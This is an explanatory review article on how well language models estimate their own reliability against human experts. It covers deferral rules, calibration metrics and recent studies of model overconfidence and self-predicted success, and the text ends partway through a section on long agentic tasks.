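# Language models' ability to judge their own competence relative to human experts

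## What a model must know to say it is more reliable than an expert

People ask large language models many questions that they would otherwise take to a doctor, a lawyer or an engineer. When a model and a particular expert face the same case, someone has to decide whose answer to use. The model can help with that decision only if it can estimate which of the two is more likely to be right on that question. A finding that models outscore physicians on a licensing exam is not enough, because it concerns a whole profession and a whole test. The model's confidence in its own answer is not enough either, because it doesn't take the expert into account.

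Before chatbots, computer scientists studied this problem in a research area called learning to defer. They wanted classifiers for medical images and content moderation that would settle some cases and pass the rest to a person. Deferring here means handing a question to another party because that party is the better choice for it. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes such a system as two functions: a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert handles the case. A language model in conversation usually has no separate rejector, so the same program must both produce an answer and judge whether that answer is the one to use.

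### The rule

Let p be the probability that the model answers this particular question correctly, and h the probability that the expert does. If a right answer is worth one point and a wrong answer nothing, the model's answer is worth p on average and the expert's is worth h. Consulting the expert also costs something in fees, delay or the expert's time. Call that cost c and measure it in the same points. Handing over is then worth h − c, and the model should do it when h − c is greater than p, or, rearranged, when

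h − p > c.

If a model has a 70% chance of being right and an expert has an 80% chance, consulting the expert raises the chance of a right answer by 0.10. That gain justifies a consultation that costs 0.05 but not one that costs 0.15, where the cost is a fraction of the damage an error would do. For example, if an error does 1,000 dollars of damage and a consultation costs 50 dollars, the cost is 0.05. Mozannar and Sontag prove that when consultation is free and all errors count the same, comparing the two chances case by case gives the lowest total error of any way to divide the cases between model and expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) extends the rule to numerical predictions, where consulting is worthwhile if the expected reduction in error exceeds the expert's fee.

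The rule differs from the older one for abstention, which means declining to answer because one's own chance of being right is too low. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers measure uncertainty in language models, compares the two. A model that can only abstain, at a fixed penalty, needs to know p, its own chance of being right, and the size of the penalty. A model that can defer to an expert should not simply hand over the questions it is least sure of. On an obscure question where the model has a 40% chance of being right and the expert 35%, deferring makes things worse. On an easy one where the model has a 90% chance and the expert 99%, deferring is better if the penalty for doing so is less than 0.09.

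### Why overall averages do not settle a case

Imagine 100 cases, of which the model gets 85 right and the expert 80. Seventy of them are routine and thirty are unusual.

| Type of case | Number | Model right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70 | 65 (93%) | 56 (80%) |
| Unusual | 30 | 20 (67%) | 24 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 85 | 80 |

Someone who knows only the bottom row will always trust the model and get 85 right answers. Knowing the two rows above it lets them give the routine cases to the model and the unusual ones to the expert, which raises the total to 65 + 24 = 89. On the unusual cases h − p is about 0.13, so consulting the expert is worthwhile if each consultation costs less than the value of 0.13 right answers.

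The totals of 85 and 80 are not enough to tell whether sorting cases by type would help. If the model were right on 85% of both types and the expert on 80% of both, sorting would gain nothing. Accuracy on each type is also an average over its cases. The model misses ten of the thirty unusual cases and the expert misses six. If the model also misses all six of the expert's, choosing between them can get at most 24 right. If they miss different cases, choosing correctly each time would get all thirty right. The value of estimating p and h more finely than by type therefore depends on how often the model and the expert miss the same cases.

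*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that grades photographs of the back of the eye for a complication of diabetes. Doctors made errors on roughly 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on 4%, but dividing the images between them lowered the error to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from how the algorithm's errors were distributed. It made none on some 40% of the images, and its mistakes were concentrated in a small group. The division also let several doctors look at each image the algorithm did not handle, so choosing between one algorithm and one doctor for each image would reduce the error by less.

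Raghu and colleagues also allow for a planner who regards a machine's error as worse than a person's. If the planner counts a machine's error double, they should prefer a doctor who is right 85% of the time to a model that is right 90% of the time, because 2 × 0.10 is more than 0.15. The more reliable party is therefore not always the one whose answer should stand.

A model's answer can also be combined with an expert's. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, collected separate forecasts from four language models on 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a probability from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. The best model's error, measured as the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, was about 25% higher than the existing forecast's. Yet a blend of all the sources, with weights learned from questions whose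 outcomes were already known, beat the existing forecast by 3.35%. They therefore distinguish replacement advantage, the gain from using the model in place of the other source, from combination value, the gain from mixing the two. Comparing p with h shows only whether there is a replacement advantage. The gain from blending was modest, and the existing forecasts came from markets or crowds more often than from anything like a single expert, so the result applies to one doctor or lawyer only by analogy.

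### Knowing p, knowing h, and knowing who can see what

To apply the rule, a model needs to estimate its own reliability on the question. In the table above, it would need little else, because the expert is right 80% of the time on both types of case and only the model's reliability varies. A model that had been told the 80% figure and noticed that it was less likely to be right on unusual cases could sort the cases correctly.

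An expert's accuracy usually varies with the type of question. A general practitioner may be right 95% of the time on common infections and 40% of the time on a rare metabolic disorder, while a specialist may have the opposite profile. So the model also needs h for this person on this kind of question, which it can't learn from its own confidence. Its confidence may be low because the question falls in a gap in its training, which the expert could well fill, or because the question is hard for everybody.

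What each party can see of the case also matters. Mozannar and Sontag allow the expert to have information that the classifier lacks, but they define h given only what the classifier sees. Two equally skilled doctors therefore have different values of h if one has examined the patient and the other has read the same chart as the model. In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, advisers learn about students' interests, struggles and personalities in regular meetings, while the algorithm uses only administrative data. Below, "private evidence" means information that only one party has, whether that is the expert or the model.

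Being better at a task is different from knowing more about a case. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) names both as reasons to expect people and machines to do better together, calling the first capability asymmetry and the second information asymmetry. A highly capable model may still add little if it works from the same facts as the expert, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls informational overlap. Conversely, an expert who is less accurate than an algorithm on average can have information it lacks, and so still deserve the last word on some cases. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes a statistical test of whether a forecaster's judgements contain information about the outcome that no algorithm could reproduce, and finds a case for keeping experts involved even where an algorithm handily outperforms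 them.

Most of the research concerns only p, the model's chance of being right, and not h, the expert's. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, is the most commonly studied property in the survey by Lin and colleagues, appearing in 59 of its 120 core papers. That emphasis is to be expected in a survey of uncertainty in language models, but experiments on handing decisions to humans also tend to avoid the question of h. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) criticizes earlier studies because they "measure confidence in isolation", and tests whether models escalate decisions to a human at the right moments. It treats the human's decision as correct by definition, which fixes h at 1. If the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for asking, the model should ask whenever p is below 75%, whoever the human is. *Language models seek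 help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) allows the expert to be fallible but states the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%) in the prompt, so the model has to use h without having to estimate it.

A classifier still in training can also adapt to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier is too simple to fit both. Trained by itself, the classifier does badly on each group. Trained together with the rejector, it can leave the larger group to the expert and concentrate on the smaller one. A general-purpose language model serves too many people to adapt to one expert in this way, so it can only compare p and h as they stand.

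### How researchers read a model's confidence

Understanding the ways of estimating p requires some idea of how developers build a language model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous quantity of text by assigning a probability to every possible token. The pre-trained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly by training it to imitate example answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a response more likely if human raters prefer it or an automatic check confirms it. Post-training also shapes much of how the model talks, including how it expresses certainty.

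Those token probabilities are one source of confidence. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability the model gives each option just before it answers. You and colleagues do this with four options, rescale the values using 1,000 separate questions so that they better fit the model's actual success rate, and take the highest as the estimate of p. For longer answers, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores the cube root of 0.36, about 0.71. This score reflects wording as well as content, so a correct answer in an unusual phrasing gets a low score. Lin and colleagues describe a variant that avoids some of this problem. Researchers show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether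 it is true, and read the probability of the token "True". All of these methods require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not give.

Anyone can ask a model how confident it is. The model answers the question and then states a number from 0 to 10, a percentage, or a phrase from a fixed scale. In the prompt printed in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), "Likely" stands for a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 and "Almost certain" for one above 0.9. Asking is easy and works with any model, but the stated confidence is generated text and may not match the token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 models on eight classification tasks and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across questions. They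 point out that token probabilities can also misrepresent a model's reliability, so the weak correlation shows that the two measures differ but not which is the better guide to p.

Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of answers that agree as its confidence. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. When the answers are free text, researchers first have to group those that mean the same thing. Ten samples also take ten times as much computation as one. The method measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.

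The remaining approach uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer of the network as it processes a question. Researchers can train a small separate predictor, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the answer is correct, using questions for which they already know the outcome. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which small post-trained models stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Probes on the same questions separated right answers from wrong ones with a score between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations evidently contained information about p that the stated confidence did not reflect. However, probes need full access to the model, and Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions still works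 when the model is carrying out a long task with tools.

A reading of confidence helps with the rule only if it moves with the model's reliability from one question to the next. In a study by You and colleagues, eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions or passed them to a stronger model that played the expert. A simple program that applied the rule from outside, using each model's stated confidence after correction, earned 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models' own choices. When the program used each model's average accuracy instead, it earned 0.185 to 0.276 points more than those choices, so question-level confidence added nothing. The arithmetic of the 100 cases still holds, because a better reading of confidence might have found the questions on which the expert was worth asking.

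## Does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

A model's stated confidence, such as "80%", can be inaccurate in two ways. Over many answers, the percentages may be higher or lower than the share the model gets right. They may also be about the same for right answers as for wrong ones. Researchers measure these faults separately because rescaling the percentages can fix only the first.

### Three measures on ten answers

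Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. Model A states 70% confidence on every question. Model B states 90% confidence on five questions and gets all five right. It states 80% confidence on the other five and gets two right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of those gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

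ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Model A's answers all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. Model B has two bins of five answers each, and its ECE is 0.5 × |1.00 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.40 − 0.80| = 0.25.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Model B is underconfident in one bin and overconfident in the other, and both gaps add to its ECE. Its overall overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and putting the 80% and 90% answers together would reduce Model B's ECE to 0.15. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that researchers rarely justify their bins, so ECE figures from different studies are only roughly comparable.

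The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Model A scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21, and model B scores (5 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.205. A model gets its best average score by reporting its true chance of being right on each question. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% scores 0.21 on average and stating 90% scores 0.25. The ECE doesn't require this, since a model can bring it to zero by giving its overall accuracy every time, as model A does.

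AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For model A every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Model B has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Its five right answers at 90% have higher confidence than all three wrong ones, which gives 15 pairs. Its two right answers at 80% tie with all three, which adds 6 × 0.5 = 3. The AUROC is 18 ÷ 21, or about 0.86.

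| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 85% |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which questions to hand to an expert. Suppose the two patterns hold over many questions, an expert is right on 80% of every kind, and each consultation subtracts 0.05 points from a score of one point per right answer. Model A's 70% is accurate for every question, so the rule h − p > c sends all ten to the expert and scores 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 points. If model B's stated confidence is taken at face value, the rule sends none and scores 7. But someone who has graded model B's past answers can treat its "80%" as 40% and its "90%" as 100%. The rule then sends only the five "80%" questions to the expert and scores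 5 + 4 − 0.25 = 8.75 points. Grading model A's past answers doesn't help in this way, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration, because AUROC ignores whether stated confidence matches accuracy. That is a fair point for a user who sees one percentage and has no record to check it against. An organization that grades its model's answers can rescale the percentages itself, so it needs the model's numbers to separate good answers from bad ones.

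Real models also show this difference between the two properties. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, calls them absolute calibration and failure prediction, and uses both ECE and AUROC because an estimator can do well on one and fail on the other. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues asked four models for their confidence on nine sets of tasks. By ECE, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was slightly better on programming problems (0.109) than on olympiad problems (0.138). But its AUROC was only 0.587 on programming, compared with 0.882 on the olympiad problems, so its confidence gave little help in finding wrong programming answers.

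### The 2022 result, and what has changed since

The idea that language models know what they know owes much to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The paper is now dated, since it studied four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), nearly always as they came out of pre-training. But much of the field's vocabulary and several of its methods still come from it.

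The first test used multiple-choice questions with lettered options and took the model's probability for each letter as its confidence. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests, the largest model's probabilities closely matched its success rate. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and the largest model chose that option too rarely even when given examples. Questions with that option require a model to judge whether each of the other answers is right, not just compare them.

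The second test measured P(True), the probability that the model gives to "true" when it judges its own answer. Without solved examples, this number was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. Showing the model five of its attempts at a question before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers such as programs. Kadavath and colleagues expected a model to find its own answers harder to judge than options written by people, since its own answers may seem plausible to it.

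In the third test, the model had to judge whether it could answer a question before proposing any answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and recorded the share that were right. They then trained the model, with an extra output added, to predict that share from the question alone, and called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage and 0.624 on school mathematics problems. After training on four kinds of task, still excluding school mathematics, its AUROC on the mathematics problems rose to 0.752, but its predictions for them went from mostly too low to too high.

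A predictor like this might learn only which questions are hard for everybody. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. A model needs this kind of self-knowledge to compare itself with an expert.

Most people now use models that have been through post-training, and those are less well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues noticed this in a brief check on a model trained with human ratings, but they could largely correct it by flattening the model's probabilities with one fixed adjustment. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, to compare six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) before and after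 post-training. Accuracy rose and calibration worsened in all six. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.040 to 0.137 for Qwen3 30B and from 0.103 to 0.245 for Gemma 3 27B.

Each model also rated its confidence in the same answer presented in two ways, once as its own earlier reply and once as a user's suggestion. On average, the models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by 0.16 on P(True) and by 0.27 when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The 2022 concern about models judging their own answers has therefore held up, and it applies to models in the form people normally use.

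Recent studies of commercial models now usually ask models to state their confidence as a percentage instead of reading token probabilities. Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration figures. They name the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception. Calibration figures for current models therefore come mostly from outside researchers, who often use small sets of questions.

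### Too sure on hard tests, not sure enough on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study, with its main analyses fixed in advance. The researchers gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The gap varied widely between question sets, as the results for six of the models on two of the sets show.

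| Model | Logic puzzles: right | Logic puzzles: confidence | Reading: right | Reading: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42% | 81% | 98% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 99% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 100% | 94% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-o3 | 97% | 82% | 98% | 76% |

The logic puzzles come from the American law school admission test and the reading questions from a college entrance exam. The puzzles were hard for three models, whose confidence exceeded their accuracy by 26 to 50 points. The reading questions were easy for all six models, and every model was underconfident on them. GPT-o3 was underconfident on both sets, since both were easy for it. The researchers dropped every puzzle on which any model gave an unusable response, leaving 86 of 230, so the percentages are imprecise, but the choice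 of puzzles is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Tests like these cannot isolate it, because logic puzzles and reading passages differ in more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore wrote a set of questions called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, for instance an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the chance that he will die within that range, so the model's probability can be compared with a true one, whereas most tests offer only a right or wrong answer.

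When a guess had to fall within one year of the correct answer, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability of being right was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points and stated confidence by 46. If confidence changes that much less than accuracy, it will usually be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Michael and colleagues attribute this effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. They add that a model, like a person, may lack relevant knowledge without realizing it.

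Part of the effect can be an artifact of calling a question hard because the model missed it. Model A in the example above was perfectly calibrated, yet on its three wrong answers its confidence was 70% and its accuracy was 0%. LifeEval avoids this problem because life tables determine how hard a question is before any model answers it.

Michael and colleagues measured how much each model's overconfidence rose as the questions got harder, and the models differed a good deal. A slope of 0 means that confidence fell as much as accuracy did, and a slope near 1 means that confidence barely changed. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and stated about 80% confidence on average, whatever the margin. The slope averaged 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

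Some of that advantage may come from memory. A judge model found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had drawn on the life tables in about 71% of their responses, and that GPT-o3 had done so in half of its responses. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one of 751 responses and still had a slope of 0.18. Reasoning models thus seem to adjust better to difficulty on this task, where the width of the margin is a visible clue that an unfamiliar legal or medical question would lack.

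### Figures for newer models

In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang and colleagues tested four models, several of them from 2026, on two broad sets of academic questions, MMLU-Pro and the harder SuperGPQA. All four models had worse ECE and AUROC on SuperGPQA. ECE measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 87% on MMLU-Pro to 67% on SuperGPQA, while its ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.059 and its AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.696. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 89% to 71%, while its ECE rose from 0.076 to 0.222 and its AUROC fell from 0.809 to 0.659. Claude's stated confidence stayed much closer to its accuracy than Gemini's did, but AUROC fell by about the same amount for both models.

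ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. A quarter of these have answers that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly gives 25% each time gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation, but newer ones did not always beat older ones. Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent models in the test and scored worse than the previous generation.

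The Brier score, which the paper uses to measure calibration, also depends on accuracy and on how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of these questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.143. It scored 0.103 (lower is better), which shows that its confidence varied usefully from question to question. Varying confidence this way was easier here than in ordinary use, because the set mixes arithmetic with unknowable facts, making it easier to tell which answers are guesses. On the unknowable questions, the best models were mildly underconfident.

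The newest models with calibration figures are in Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a small single-author audit. Six models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, averaging 98.5, and got 82.9% right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rated 97 answers at 90 or above, averaging 94.5, and got 94.8% of those right. It rated another 20 between 80 and 89 and got 65% of those right. The expected calibration error (ECE) from those bins is about 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.05 for Claude Fable 5.

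Sánchez also gave the models an easier quiz on reading values off images of charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on the quiz, with 97.1% accuracy and an average confidence of 97.9. Its average confidence was practically the same on the documents, where it was wrong one time in six. Claude Fable 5 also got 97.1% of the quiz right, but its average confidence was only 89.3. On the documents, its accuracy fell to 89.4% while its average confidence rose slightly, to about 92. This is weaker evidence than LifeEval because the quiz and the documents differ in kind as well as in difficulty, but the same pattern appears in models a year or more newer.

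Sánchez's automatic grader made the models look more overconfident than they were, because it sometimes rejected a right answer in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". When the relevant documents were mixed with many irrelevant ones, the six models had given a confidence of 80 or more to 72% of the answers graded wrong. After the grading was provisionally corrected, that share fell to about 50%.

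### Confidence that nobody asks for

Users rarely ask a model for a percentage and are more likely to judge its confidence from wording such as "I think" or "might". In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how informative this wording is. Five open-weight models answered 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form that left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became one about which tribe "this chief" led. The researchers asked the models to answer accurately and concisely but did not ask them to express doubt. Two of the researchers then graded the answers and coded the wording of each as hedged, plain or emphatic.

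The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a user who checked only the hedged answers would miss 75.3% of the errors. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time. Hedging was therefore only a weak sign of error. If answers are classed only as hedged or unhedged, the AUROC is about 0.57, which is 0.5 (chance) plus half the difference between the two hedging rates. Sadi and colleagues, who used all three categories, report 0.56.

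The incomplete questions are a good test of whether models hedge when they guess, because answering one requires guessing who or what it is about. The models asked for clarification on about a third of these questions and answered the rest, getting 52.0% of their answers wrong, compared with 39.1% on the complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, only slightly more than the 22.3% for complete ones, and the difference could easily be chance.

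The coding calls for some caution because the two raters at first agreed only moderately on what counted as a hedge. They reached full agreement after rereading their definitions and coding the answers again. The models also ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The AUROCs for stated percentages in *Confidence Comes from Experience* range from 0.59 to 0.90 on question answering and programming, but they come from different models and questions, so the gap between them and 0.56 is only suggestive. If the gap holds up, users learn more by asking for a number than by reading the tone of the answer.

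### Why the hard-easy effect matters for comparison with experts

People tend to ask experts the questions they cannot answer themselves, and many of those are also hard for models. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong, compared with 34.0% of general ones, and the gap was at least 21 percentage points for every model. More than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, so the gap partly reflects trick questions as well as specialist knowledge. Still, if models' confidence falls too little as questions get harder, they will be most overconfident on the questions where people most need an expert.

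Because of this effect, a model following the rule h − p > c can keep questions it should pass to the expert and pass on questions it should keep. Suppose the consultation cost c is 0.05 and the model states 80% confidence on every question. On a hard question, where the model is right 50% of the time and the expert 70%, the model keeps the question because its stated confidence is higher than the expert's accuracy. The user loses 0.15 compared with asking the expert. On an easy question, where the model is right 97% of the time and the expert 90%, the stated 80% makes the expert look better by 0.10, so the model hands the question over. The user loses 0.12 compared with keeping the model's answer.

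Subtracting a fixed amount from every stated confidence doesn't fix miscalibration. The 11 models in the study by Michael and colleagues were overconfident by nine points on average. Subtracting nine points from their stated confidence on LifeEval would leave it almost 16 points too high on the hardest version and increase their underconfidence on the easiest from 11.5 points to 20.5. A useful correction has to depend on how hard the question is for the particular model, which the stated confidence was supposed to convey.

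Asking models directly how hard a question is may not work much better. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment, language models took a graduate economics exam and rated the difficulty of each problem. They recognized the hardest problems as hard, but on the rest, their ratings had little to do with how often they succeeded. Red herrings hurt their performance most on problems they had rated easy. If the same is true of professional questions, a model's judgment that a question is routine is little assurance that the model won't be misled by a detail in the case.

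A model that can tell hard questions from easy ones may be recognizing only what everyone finds hard, which isn't enough to choose between the model and an expert. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by rating each question according to how many of the other three models got it right, then comparing only answers to questions with the same rating. Their estimator, which combines stated confidence with the model's past record on similar tasks, still had an AUROC of 0.79, and stated confidence alone had about 0.74. Stated confidence therefore carries information about the particular model that a question's general difficulty doesn't explain. But the ratings were based only on language models' answers, and those models may share gaps that human experts don't have. A question that all four models get wrong counts as hard, even if any cardiologist could answer it.

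## Predicting success before attempting a task

Someone choosing whether to give a task to a model or to an expert needs an estimate of the chance of success before either starts. A model's self-predicted accuracy is its stated chance of success on a question or task it has not yet attempted. An early example was the P(IK) score that Kadavath and colleagues trained in 2022 for trivia questions.

A model has less information when it predicts its success on a task than when it judges an answer it has already produced. After writing a program, it can reread the code and look for bugs, but beforehand it has only the wording of the request and whatever it has learned about its own successes and failures. This hardly matters for a short question, because the model can quickly answer first and judge afterwards. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools, may spend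 hours on an attempt or damage something by failing, so the p in the rule h − p > c has to be estimated in advance.

### Taking on coding tasks for money

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), the fullest study of such estimates, reports three experiments on models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. In the first, each model read 1,140 Python programming problems and estimated its percentage chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The researchers told the models that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models then tried to solve the problems in a separate run. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise work out the solution before giving its estimate.

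Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so they tended to predict a higher chance of success on problems they could solve. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at this than weaker ones. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with general capability and AUROC seemed to improve, although most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

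The second experiment offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. The model earned a dollar for a correct program and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. Earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them. For a contract with a chance p of success, the expected profit is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, which is positive when p is above 50%. The researchers ran 512 such sequences and chose the problems so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract therefore earned nothing on average, the same as declining every one. A model that knew exactly which problems it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

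Experience of failure helped some models, especially the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, but not others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts over time, and from the fifth contract on it accepted about half, the ideal rate. Its profits rose accordingly. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model's average estimate was still above 50% on the ninth contract, even though each model had been unable to solve about half of the problems.

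The better models profited by becoming choosier about which contracts they accepted. For most models AUROC rose only slightly over the nine contracts, so the gains did not come mainly from getting better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones. A model that states 95% for problems it can solve and 75% for problems it can't separates them perfectly, but if it accepts anything above 50%, it accepts them all and earns nothing. If a few losses lead it to accept only contracts above 85%, it earns the full 50 cents. Real models separate the problems much less cleanly than this.

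Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the decisions made sense given the models' own estimates. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time and looked for a cut-off in each group, above which the model accepted and below which it declined. A cut-off predicted nearly all of the decisions of every model. They then used the cut-offs to work out how much each model valued money. At its cut-off, a rational agent should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

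q × u(w + 1) + (1 − q) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the money it has, u(w) is the value it places on having that much, and q is the cut-off. Suppose a model with no money accepts only when its estimate is above 70%. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.3, and losing a dollar matters to it a little over twice as much as winning one. All the models turned out to be averse to risk in this way, and all valued more money above less.

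Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational and that the errors came from the estimates. The test is lenient because it fits the cut-offs to the same decisions it is used to explain, and any model that consistently follows its stated confidence will do well. But that consistency matters for deferral because it suggests that a model's stated confidence is connected to what it does, so a better estimate of p should lead to better choices about which tasks to take on.

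### Estimates during long tasks

Barkan and colleagues expected estimates to improve as a model became familiar with a task. Their third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. They tested ten set-ups, five using OpenAI models and five using Anthropic models, some with reasoning switched on.

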